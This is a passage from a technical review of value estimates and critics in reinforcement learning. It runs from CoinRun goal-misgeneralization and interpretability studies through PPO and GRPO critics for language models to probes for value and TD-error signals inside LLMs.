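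The result is strong evidence that the behaviour doesn't follow the critic's ranking of states, but weaker evidence about goals. No training episode included the space behind the wall, so the critic's low estimates there are extrapolations. A policy that had only learned to press right would also pass through the wall every time, and calling that a goal adds little to the description.

### An interpretability experiment and its critic

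The OpenAI study of CoinRun found a feature that responded to coins and raised the value estimate. Langosco's group ran OpenAI's published agent on levels with moved coins, and that agent too ignored the coins. When they repeated the attribution analysis on these levels, coins generally no longer received positive attribution, and no single feature seemed to detect coins regardless of context. They regarded the results as somewhat inconclusive.

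Jacob Hilton, one of the authors of the OpenAI study, publicly agreed with their conclusion about the agent's behaviour but pointed out several problems with the attribution experiment:

- CoinRun exists in two versions. OpenAI's agent trained on the original, while the test levels came from the Procgen version, which leaves out the speed display. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
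- The researchers used the modified levels both to choose the most important directions in the activations and to compute the attributions. A direction for coins might still affect the value estimate but be too weak to make the list. Choosing the directions on unmodified levels would test this.
- A lower attribution has two possible causes. The early layers may detect the coin less strongly, or the later layers may give the detection less weight.
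- Pictures of the images that activate a feature most can mislead. One feature's top examples all showed buzzsaws, although it often responded to platforms without any.

The comparison of average value estimates doesn't require choosing directions, because it uses only the critic's output. It shows that the coin doesn't affect the estimate, but it can't show whether the network fails to detect the coin or detects it and gives it no weight.

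### Looking for a value estimate inside a policy network

If an agent's critic is a poor guide to its policy, an interpreter might look for a value estimate in the policy network itself. A policy can choose the right actions without estimating future reward, as a perfect inspector does in the assembly line example. But the information measures suggest that a trained actor's features usually do contain value information, so the question is whether an interpreter can find it and whether the policy uses it.

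Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for it in PPO agents that play Pong against each other, in work they described in a forum post as an initial exploration. Pong is zero-sum, so the same moment should have opposite values for the two players. This let them train a linear probe without labels, by making its outputs for the two players' views cancel out. They added a term to stop the probe from outputting zero for everything. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict the critic's output.

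The unsupervised probe recovered something like the value in the critic's late layers, but in the actor only the supervised probe did. There, the unsupervised probe instead recovered which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. This is a general difficulty with unsupervised probing, because the ball's side also reverses when the players swap views, so it satisfies the probe's training condition just as well as value does.

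The study is only suggestive. Dumas and colleagues didn't compare the probes numerically with the critic's output or with measured returns, and the critic was poor, rating most positions as about even until the ball had passed a player. The probe trained on labels may also have combined the positions of the ball and paddle into a prediction that the actor never computes. As a sharper test, a reader of the post suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing distances and checking whether the probe's output changes as expected reward would. Intervening on the activations would show whether the policy uses the estimate.

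In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of intervention on an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and found a plan in its activations. The agent is a recurrent network (one that carries its activations over from step to step) whose policy and value heads both read the same final layer. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that mark the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. Editing the channels for box and agent movements produced a chosen alternative action in 88.1% of cases.

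When two possible paths conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. These activations therefore rank alternatives, which is closer to an advantage than to a value. But the network may also contain a value estimate, since the study didn't test for one and 21 of the channels had no clear label.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the same kind of agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step incurs a small penalty. Judged by the board alone, these cycles only lose reward. But the agent's plan improves faster during them than at other times, and giving the network six extra rounds of computation at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The benefit is in the network's activations, so a value function defined only on the board would not capture it.

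### Reading an agent's goals from its critic

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument", not a second agent. The CoinRun critic accurately measured how close the agent was to reward in training levels, but treating the peak of its output as the agent's goal would have led to the wrong prediction in all 114 episodes with a permeable wall.

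A high value estimate is best used to suggest candidate goals, which then need to be tested on levels where they lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures the agent's return on such levels twice, once with the true reward and once with a reward for the suspected proxy, which the agent never trained on. Policies that earned little true reward still did well on the proxy reward, so they had not simply become incompetent.

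A critic's value estimate is also an unreliable warning that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In a level with a moved coin, the estimate rises normally as the agent runs toward the wall. The first clear sign of trouble is the missing reward at the end, after the agent has passed the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after mistakes had happened.

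Correcting the critic would not necessarily correct the agent. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function, because the actor generalizes in its own way. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often.

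## Critics in reinforcement learning of language models

The CoinRun critic was accurate on its training levels and misleading elsewhere, but critics for language models are often inaccurate even on the kind of text they were trained on. These errors are easy to measure, because anyone with the model can generate new continuations from any point in a response.

### Text generation as a decision process

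A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat each response as an episode. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition simply appends that token. In most of the work below, the prompt is a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answer. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and there is no discount. The value of a partial response is then

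V(s) = the probability that the current model, continuing from s, finishes correctly

A value estimate of 0.81 is much less ambiguous for a language model than in a game, because it can't reflect a delay or a penalty. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's own later choices. The advantage of a token is the change in value it causes. If the chance of success is 0.9 before a token and 0.1 after it, the token's advantage is −0.8.

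The value still depends on the policy. The same half-finished proof might be worth 0.9 to a strong model and 0.2 to a weak one. Two other kinds of model also score text, but their scores don't depend on which model will continue it. A reward model judges a finished response, and its score defines what training aims for. A process reward model judges each intermediate step, usually for correctness, and its scores become extra rewards. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an exploitable error in a process reward model changes the goal of training, while a critic's estimate is only a baseline and leaves the goal unchanged on average. Strictly, the critic leaves the goal unchanged only when λ = 1.

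### Checking a critic by continuing the text

The critic is usually a second language model, often a copy of the policy, with an output layer that produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. It makes an estimate at every token and is trained to predict the outcome of the response.

To get a reference value, researchers have the model continue the partial response K times and compute the share of continuations that succeed. The standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K), which is at most 0.031 for 256 continuations. This check is slow for agents that act over many turns. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 4 billion weights needed 3 to 6 seconds for each step of a game, so they let a random policy play the continuations. That is fast, but it measures the value of the random policy rather than the agent's.

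*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared PPO critics' estimates with reference values computed from 256 sampled continuations per step. For a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition problems, the share of estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to about 65% during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%). Its errors grew toward the end of a response, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied.

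The critics nonetheless looked well trained by the standard measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the targets. It can be high even if a critic doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 1.0 at two points in a response to an easy problem, and 0 and 0.2 at two points in a response to a hard one. A critic that outputs 0.9 throughout the first response and 0.1 throughout the second explains 94% of the variance in these values.

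Explained variance is even less informative when the target contains the critic's own output. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a critic on targets bootstrapped with λ = 0.99. Its explained variance quickly approached 1 while the policy's training remained unstable.

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's critic with averages over nine continuations per reasoning step. These estimates were within 0.05 of the reference values 70–90% of the time, and the resulting models solved more problems than those trained with PPO. Each iteration took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-weight model, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took. Since the two methods differed only in their value estimates, this is good evidence that the critic's errors were limiting the policy's performance.

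### Training without a critic

Most researchers chose a simpler way to avoid a bad critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Every token in response i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

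If one of four responses succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the successful response gets a normalized advantage of 1.73, and every token in the others gets −0.58, including those in correct steps before a mistake. The group's mean reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prompt, so adding a critic helps only if it provides information about the states after the prompt.

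Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek's R1 model showed strong results with GRPO, because critics use memory, add complexity and give unreliable value estimates. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a critic for a language model is typically as large as the model itself and doubles the memory requirements.

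Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their analysis uses two numbers for each method. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the ideal one, and the noise scale ν is the variance of the update relative to its squared average size. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the actual and ideal updates is approximately

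c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100 because its critic reduces noise but adds bias, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, the formula gives 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it gives 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two values are equal at 1,500 responses.

In the experiments, PPO generally led on mathematics problems when batches were small. GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic from about 1,000 responses per update, and matched the version that relied least on it from about 256. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO led until the largest batch, about 2,000 responses, though each of those results comes from a single training run. A rough critic can therefore be useful when responses take a lot of compute to generate. Several groups have investigated why critics for language models are so inaccurate.

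### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next while the critic's estimate hardly moved, which they call value flattening.

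They trace it partly to the loss. With one reward at the end, no discount and λ = 1, the target is the same outcome R at all T tokens. Let v̄ be the average of the predictions v₁ to v_T, and write each error as (vₜ − v̄) + (v̄ − R). After squaring and averaging, the cross term disappears because the deviations from v̄ sum to zero, which leaves

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

When the target is the same throughout a response, the critic's mean squared error is the squared error of its average prediction plus the variance of its predictions within the response, so any variation adds to the loss. Suppose the critic predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 at three points in a response that turns out to be correct, with a target of 1. The loss is (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.187, of which 0.160 comes from the average and 0.027 from the variance. A critic that predicted 0.6 throughout would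 have a loss of 0.160.

This doesn't mean that the loss favours flat predictions in general. For a state with true value q, the average loss over many continuations is (v − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when v = q. If the true values at the three points are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the comparison reverses:

| Predictions | Loss on the one correct response | Average loss over many continuations from each point |
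|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.187 | 0.213 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.240 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.400 |

With enough continuations from each point, the average targets differ between points, and a critic that predicts those averages has the lowest loss. The variance penalty matters because the training data almost never contain that many continuations. Li and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, so the critic was trained on eight outcomes for the prompt itself. After a few dozen tokens, the responses have usually diverged, and each state appears only once, with the same outcome as thousands of neighbouring states. To learn the true values, the critic has to generalize from similar text in other responses, and where it can't, flat predictions fit the data better.

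Li and colleagues' second explanation is that neighbouring tokens produce nearly the same update. If the estimate is v = w·h, where h is the last hidden layer's activations, the gradient of the squared error (v − R)² with respect to w is 2(v − R)h. Adjacent states differ by one token and have similar activations, so a long response pushes the weights many times in almost the same direction. They found that gradients became less similar as tokens got farther apart.

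They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. The true value of each square is the chance of reaching the goal, so the errors are easy to measure. As the grid grew, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. This shows that flattening is not specific to language. It is weak evidence for the variance penalty, though, because the training settings stayed the same while the task got larger, and an undertrained critic would also give smooth estimates.

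Their remedy applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, and at a fourth point near the end of long responses. To measure the effect on changes within a response, they subtracted each response's average from both the estimates and the references. The mean squared error between the resulting values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% points. The median effective rank of the activations within a response rose from 4.33 to 5.63, so the states became somewhat easier to tell apart. This version of effective rank is computed from the entropy of the eigenvalues, so the numbers are not comparable with those for Atari agents. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.6%, against 37.6% for ordinary PPO and 39.3% for GRPO. With an 8-billion-weight model, the gain over PPO was only 2 points.

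The evidence supports the remedy better than it supports the explanation. When the researchers placed the three points at random, the score was 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Yet both explanations predict an improvement over ordinary PPO, because three random points also remove almost all of the repeated targets and are usually far apart in a response of thousands of tokens. Covering the end of the response may matter more. Repetitive text appeared in 18.3% of responses without the fourth point and in 1.1% with it.

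With λ = 1, a flat critic also does limited harm, because an inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them. Suppose the true value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at a mistake, and the response fails. A critic stuck at 0.6 gives every token an advantage of −0.6, much as GRPO would. An accurate critic gives −0.9 to the tokens up to and including the mistake and −0.1 to the later ones, which didn't cause the failure. With λ = 0, the accurate critic would give −0.8 to the mistake alone, while the flat critic would give the whole −0.6 to the last token.

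### Critics that reason before they score

Shan and colleagues argue from computational complexity that a critic that reads the text once and outputs a number may be unable to represent the value function. Theorists have constructed decision processes whose values are P-complete to compute, which means as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer of fixed depth that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which most theorists believe is much smaller than P. A transformer that can write out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P.

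This worst-case argument shows that some value functions are too hard for such a critic. It does not show that the chance of solving a school or competition problem is one of them, and training needs only approximate values. Shan and colleagues therefore tested the prediction that larger critics would not help. They froze an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion weights to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot between seeds.

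Their alternative, a generative critic, keeps the language model's ability to generate text. Its prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the size of the model being judged and that model's recent success rate. The critic writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by 10. It first trains on some example reasoning, then by reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (R − v)², where v is its estimate. On average this reward is highest when v is closest to the true value, so the goal is the same as an ordinary critic's. Errors were lower at every size, fell as the critic grew, and varied less between seeds.

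To see how well critics compare alternatives, the researchers sampled several possible next segments of a response and counted how often each critic ranked the best one first:

| Candidates | Chance | One-pass critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The one-pass critic is only slightly better than chance here. The generative critic's mean squared error was 20% lower than the one-pass critic's on problems like those in training, and about 50% lower on unfamiliar material (problems from a harder mathematics competition and graduate-level science questions).

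GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that had written the example reasoning, had a mean squared error of 0.164 when prompted to act as the critic. Telling it the size and success rate of the model it was judging reduced the error to 0.129. The errors were much lower for the trained generative critic (0.051) and the one-pass critic (0.067 on familiar problems). Recognizing a mistake in a solution is a different skill from predicting whether a particular model will recover from it. A person who reads a partial solution and thinks a critic's estimate is too low may, like GPT-5, be judging the text rather than the model that will continue it.

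Unlike the other critics in this report, a generative critic explains its estimates in words. In one example, its estimate dropped from 0.6 to 0.1 when the model wrongly dismissed a valid solution, and its text identified the error. This is a single selected example, and it does not prove that the written reasoning determined the score. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as PPO. The final average on six benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for PPO with a pretrained one-pass critic and 50.2% for GRPO.

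### Other diagnoses from 2026

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, object to discarding responses that hit the length limit, because this skews the critic's training sample. Suppose a model hits the limit in half of its attempts and gets 90% of the others right. Its chance of success is 0.45, but a critic trained only on finished responses learns 0.9. If the actor's training drops the same responses, nothing discourages the model from hitting the limit. They therefore discard these responses when training the actor but keep them for the critic. They also found that prompts with noisy outcomes can dominate the critic's updates, so they reduce the weight of those prompts.

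In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the data used to pretrain critics. Only 5.0% of the untrained model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for the same model late in training. A critic pretrained only on the early responses could learn to predict that long responses fail. Pretraining on responses from models of different strengths gave more accurate estimates early in training and a better final policy, although the mixed dataset also differed in size.

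Shen and colleagues found that the critic's new output layer, with 2,048 weights, accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient in the first ten updates. A cap on the size of the whole gradient therefore leaves very little room for the rest of the network to learn. However, raising the cap tenfold left the final value loss unchanged at 0.20. Starting the output layer with smaller weights helped more, cutting the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21.

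A different approach is to restrict what the critic can output. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary critics predicted values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. They pass the output z through

V = ½ + arctan(z)/π

which always lies between 0 and 1. This stabilized training on a small test set, and on a larger one removing it slowed learning. They also let the critic see the reference answer, which sped up its learning but led to earlier overfitting in the small test. Their full method matched or beat a variant of GRPO while sampling one response per prompt instead of 16.

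Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed how the estimates at neighbouring tokens relate to each other. By Bayes' rule, the value of a partial response changes after token a according to

log-odds of V(s′) − log-odds of V(s) = log [ P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ]

where the log-odds of V is log(V/(1 − V)). If the chance of success is 0.6, the odds are 1.5. A token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones raises the odds to 4.5 and the chance to 0.82. An ordinary critic estimates each value separately, whereas theirs outputs a change at each token, adds the changes up, and converts the sum into a probability. Nothing forces the individual changes to equal the true log ratios, because the training target is still only the final outcome.

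One test measured whether critics at least get the direction of change right. An ordinary PPO critic was right 50.34% of the time at the start of training and 45.91% at the end, no better than guessing. In one response, the model moved from a correct equation to a false claim that it had only one solution. The chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04. Part of the poor average may come from noise, since many steps change the value very little and a reference based on 128 continuations can get the sign of a small change wrong. But restricting the test to clearer changes did not improve the ordinary critic's accuracy much.

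In the cleanest comparison, with the actor frozen and the same loss, the new critic's directional accuracy was only slightly higher than an ordinary critic's, at 52.71% against 50.70%, or 53.94% against 51.14% on the clearer changes. Yet during full training, the policy's average mathematics score was 7.0 to 8.4 points higher than PPO's. The size of this gain suggests that the new critic also helps in some other way, perhaps by making training more stable, and Wang and colleagues did observe smaller gradients in the actor.

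Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, blame the separation between critic and actor. Their critic reads the actor's own hidden layers and attention, and adds fewer than 0.5% new weights. They also replace the constant discount with a number for each token, which is higher when the actor's attention is concentrated on a few earlier tokens. In runs with a 4-billion-weight model, the two changes worked best together:

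| Discount | Critic | Explained variance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Ordinary | −0.15 | 52.6% |
| Varies by token | Ordinary | −0.08 | 55.2% |
| Constant | Reads the actor's layers | 0.45 | 56.4% |
| Varies by token | Reads the actor's layers | 0.52 | 61.4% |

GRPO reached 53.8%. A negative explained variance means that the critic predicted worse than a constant guess. The target here is a discounted return, not the chance of finishing correctly. The discount averaged 0.61 per token, so a certain success 20 tokens ahead has a value of about 0.61²⁰ ≈ 0.00005. A critic can therefore fit this target well without knowing whether a half-finished solution will succeed. The results show that the method trains a better policy, but they don't show that its critic has learned what the other critics fail to learn.

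Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, do without a trained critic and share outcomes between responses, since each state occurs only once. Their first method, Numca, treats the numbers in a mathematical solution as milestones. When several responses have produced the same set of numbers, it uses their average outcome as the value of each. The second, Hista, averages outcomes from other responses, giving more weight to those in which the language model's hidden states are similar, so it needs no rule about what counts as a milestone.

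A comparison of value estimates for about 5,000 partial solutions from a frozen model found an average absolute error of 0.136 for Numca and 0.164 for GRPO's group average. A PPO critic that had not trained on those solutions had an error of 0.161, and its estimates were nearly identical to the group averages. Each reference value was estimated from only 20 continuations, which would give even a perfect estimator an error of up to 0.09, so the proportional gap between the methods' true errors may be larger. Numca's advantage disappeared on science questions, where numbers rarely mark progress.

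### What the estimates keep track of

A critic that reproduces the group average has learned how hard each prompt is for the current model. Other measurements suggest that critics are fairly good at this. Shen and colleagues found that a 35-billion-weight critic's estimate at the start of a response tended to be higher on prompts where fresh attempts had a higher average outcome. Their rewards are +1 for success and −1 for failure, so a failure has an advantage of −1.8 on a prompt with a value of 0.8, but only −0.1 on a prompt with a value of −0.9. In long failed responses, the average advantages were below −1 for easy prompts and close to 0 for hard ones.

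They also used these estimates to pick training prompts that the model had an intermediate chance of solving. This raised the 35-billion-parameter model's best average score from 79.0% to 80.5% when it trained on groups of responses, and from 74.4% to 76.9% when it trained on one response per prompt. Choosing prompts this way requires a critic that can judge difficulty before the model has written anything.

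Critics also learn something about whole responses. Li and colleagues averaged an ordinary critic's estimates over each response and measured how well this average separated correct responses from incorrect ones. The separation improved during training, but the share of the variation in the critic's estimates that occurred within responses shrank. With their sparse loss, both the separation and this share increased, so improving one doesn't require reducing the other.

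The evidence that critics track changes within a response is much weaker. They were near chance at identifying the direction of change and modestly better than chance at ranking next steps. The only other evidence is a few examples in which an estimate moved at a sensible point. In one, from Shen and colleagues, the estimate rose as the model identified candidate answers and again when it settled on the right one. Most of the systematic tests used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, so larger critics may do better.

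The overall level of a critic's output along a response is therefore more reliable than its rises and falls. Checking a particular drop takes little compute. If the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 at some sentence, sampling 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it gives a difference in success rate with a standard error of at most 0.07, which is small enough to tell whether the model's chances really fell.

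## Value and prediction-error signals inside language models

Most open-source developers now train language models by reinforcement learning without a critic, but a model's activations may still contain an estimate of how well it is doing. Training on text alone could produce such an estimate, because a model that can tell a promising proof from one that will fail can better predict the rest of the text. Several groups have looked for this estimate with probes, sparse autoencoders and steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs). All of them report some kind of signal, but what it represents is less clear.

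### Four readings of one signal

When only a correct answer earns a reward, expected reward equals well-calibrated confidence, so an experiment can separate the two only by varying the size of the reward. Value also tends to correlate with how positive the text sounds and how easy the problem is.

| Other reading | A case where it differs from expected reward |
|---|---|
| Confidence | A 10% chance of 50 points has a value of 5, and a certain single point has a value of 1 |
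| Positive tone | A cheerful solution can be wrong |
| Problem difficulty | A mistake halfway through a solution lowers the value, but the problem is as hard as before |

There is also the question of whether the model uses the signal, which a probe alone can't answer.

### Llama on three small tasks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They describe it as trained only to predict the next token. Its weights stay fixed during the experiments, so it has to learn each task from the record of earlier attempts in its prompt.

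In the two-step task, the model first picks left or right, which earns no points but leads to an "apple" or an "orange" state. It then picks left or right again, receives its points, and the episode ends. Over 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run, the model scored well above chance and often found the best pair of moves. A version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

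The task is informative because the first move earns no reward. A TD learner can still have a large error after that move if it reaches a state where it expects many points, while a learner that tracks only immediate rewards would have an error of zero.

Demircan and colleagues fitted both kinds of learner to the model's choices. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 2729 for Q-learning, a form of TD learning whose target uses the value of the best next action, and 2864 for the learner that ignores later rewards. The gap of 135 over 100 runs means the choices in a typical run were about four times as probable under Q-learning. A rule that repeats earlier choices scored 5745, worse than guessing.

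To find the learning signal inside the model, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the model's 80 blocks of layers. They also ran versions of the task in which the rewards or transitions changed midway, which causes large TD errors. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner. The correlation alone is modest evidence, because it accounts for about a third of the variation, the feature was selected from many candidates, and the researchers averaged the Q-learner's TD error over the last four transitions partly because this fitted well.

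The intervention is better evidence. When the researchers switched off this feature before each choice, the model scored significantly worse and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. Multiplying the feature by −10 weakened the correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in block 34 with the lowest correlation to the TD error, and this did not make the choices less like Q-learning. The control is lenient because a feature with almost no correlation may rarely be active, in which case removing it would have little effect regardless of what it represented. A control feature with similar activity would be a stricter test.

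In the second task, the prompt showed the moves of a Q-learning agent on a 5 × 5 grid, and Llama had to predict the agent's next move. It predicted better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, which shows that it wasn't just continuing a familiar sequence. Switching off four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75 made the predictions much worse, while switching off control features made little difference. The rewards belong to the agent in the prompt, so the features can't represent Llama's own expected reward. They are more likely part of a general ability to follow a learner's progress.

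A simpler explanation is that the model copies the moves from the best episode so far. On the small grid, where every episode started in the same place, this rule made nearly the same predictions as Llama. On a 7 × 7 grid with random starting places, the rule's accuracy fell to about chance, while Llama still predicted the agent's moves.

The third task had no rewards. The researchers arranged 15 words in three groups of five, linked each word to four others, and generated a sequence by random walk. The best possible accuracy at predicting the next word was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Its features matched the successor representation (a maximum correlation of 0.62) better than a table of one-step transition probabilities (0.49). They also matched the TD errors for learning that representation (0.60) much better than the surprise of a learner that counts transitions (0.18). Switching off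 the best TD feature, in block 64, lowered accuracy to 18.9% and distorted the grouping of the words in the next block.

Positive tone can't explain the graph result, because the sequence contains no good or bad news. The result is better evidence of what Llama represents than of how Llama learned to represent it. With a discount of 0.99, the successor representation includes states far in the future, so any slowly changing code for the current group would probably correlate with it too. The correlations with TD errors also recovered soon after the removal, which suggests that other features carry similar information.

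Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B and found similar correlations, although both models did worse than Llama on the two-step task. A model can apparently contain a TD-like signal but use it poorly. The researchers did not identify which parts of the network compute the signal.

### How a transformer could carry out TD learning

*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network with fixed weights can run a learning algorithm. The paper uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step.

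The input has one column for each past step i. The column holds the features φᵢ of the state, the discounted features γφᵢ′ of the next state, and the reward. A final column holds the features of the state to be valued, with zeros below. Let yⱼ be the bottom entry of column j, which starts as the reward for that step. Wang and colleagues choose weights such that each layer changes only these bottom entries:

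yⱼ ← yⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢᵀCᵀ(φⱼ − γφⱼ′)

where n is the number of past steps and the matrix C acts as a step size. After every layer, the bottom entry for each past step equals its TD error under the current estimates, and the entry in the final column equals minus the value estimate. One layer is one round of TD updates on the whole record.

The three-state chain, in which leaving state 3 earns 1 and γ is 0.9, makes this concrete. If each state has its own feature and C is set for a full step, the network computes:

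| After layer | TD errors for states 1, 2, 3 | Value estimates for states 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0, 0 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

The reward moves back one state per layer, so the number of layers limits how far ahead the network can look.

Wang and colleagues then trained such transformers by TD learning on many random tasks, and the weights consistently converged to ones that perform TD updates. The training did not require this, since the same architecture can implement other algorithms, such as one that adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation. Their proof covers only a single layer. It shows that once the weights are in a certain set that includes the TD solution, training keeps them there, but it does not show that training reaches this set.

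*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the TD weights minimize a natural training loss when all layers share their weights and the number of layers grows without limit. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use, and *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves one for models that write out intermediate steps. All three proofs restrict the weights to a sparse pattern chosen in advance.

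These results make it plausible that Llama runs something like TD learning, but they come from networks trained to estimate values, whereas Llama was trained to predict text. Accurate value estimates would not prove that Llama uses TD learning either. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a loss on the final estimate alone can't identify the TD update, because different step sizes lead to the same final estimate. In the chain, half-sized steps would also end at 0.81, but more slowly. Researchers have to examine the intermediate layers to identify the algorithm. If a model used Wang and colleagues' construction, TD errors for states far from the reward would appear in deeper layers than errors for states close to it.

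### A few units that predict success

On mathematics problems, researchers can compare a model's activations with its actual chance of finishing correctly. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) did this in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* by training a probe with two layers of weights. The probe reads one hidden layer and learns by TD from the model's own responses, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In effect, it is a small critic attached to an existing language model.

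Xu and colleagues scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance). They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The score hardly dropped even when less than 1% of the layer's units remained. They call these remaining units value neurons.

They motivate the search with a formula for an idealized agent whose reward includes a bonus for randomness:

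log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

where τ sets the size of the bonus. They suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode value. But the right-hand side is an advantage, which doesn't change if every action value in the state rises by the same amount. The formula gives a reason to expect a model to encode which continuation is better, and less reason to expect it to encode how good its overall situation is.

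The main evaluation reads the probe at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Value then differs between prompts only because some problems are harder for the model than others, so the test can't separate expected reward from difficulty. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value units had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the model's stated confidence. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value units on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also report the units' score at whichever level of pruning worked best, which inflates it somewhat. At the end of the response, the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

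To test whether the model depends on these units, they set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on competition problems. The model, a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights, normally solves 75.2% of them.

| Layer | Value units | Random units | Units from a next-token probe | Units with the largest weights | Units picked by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
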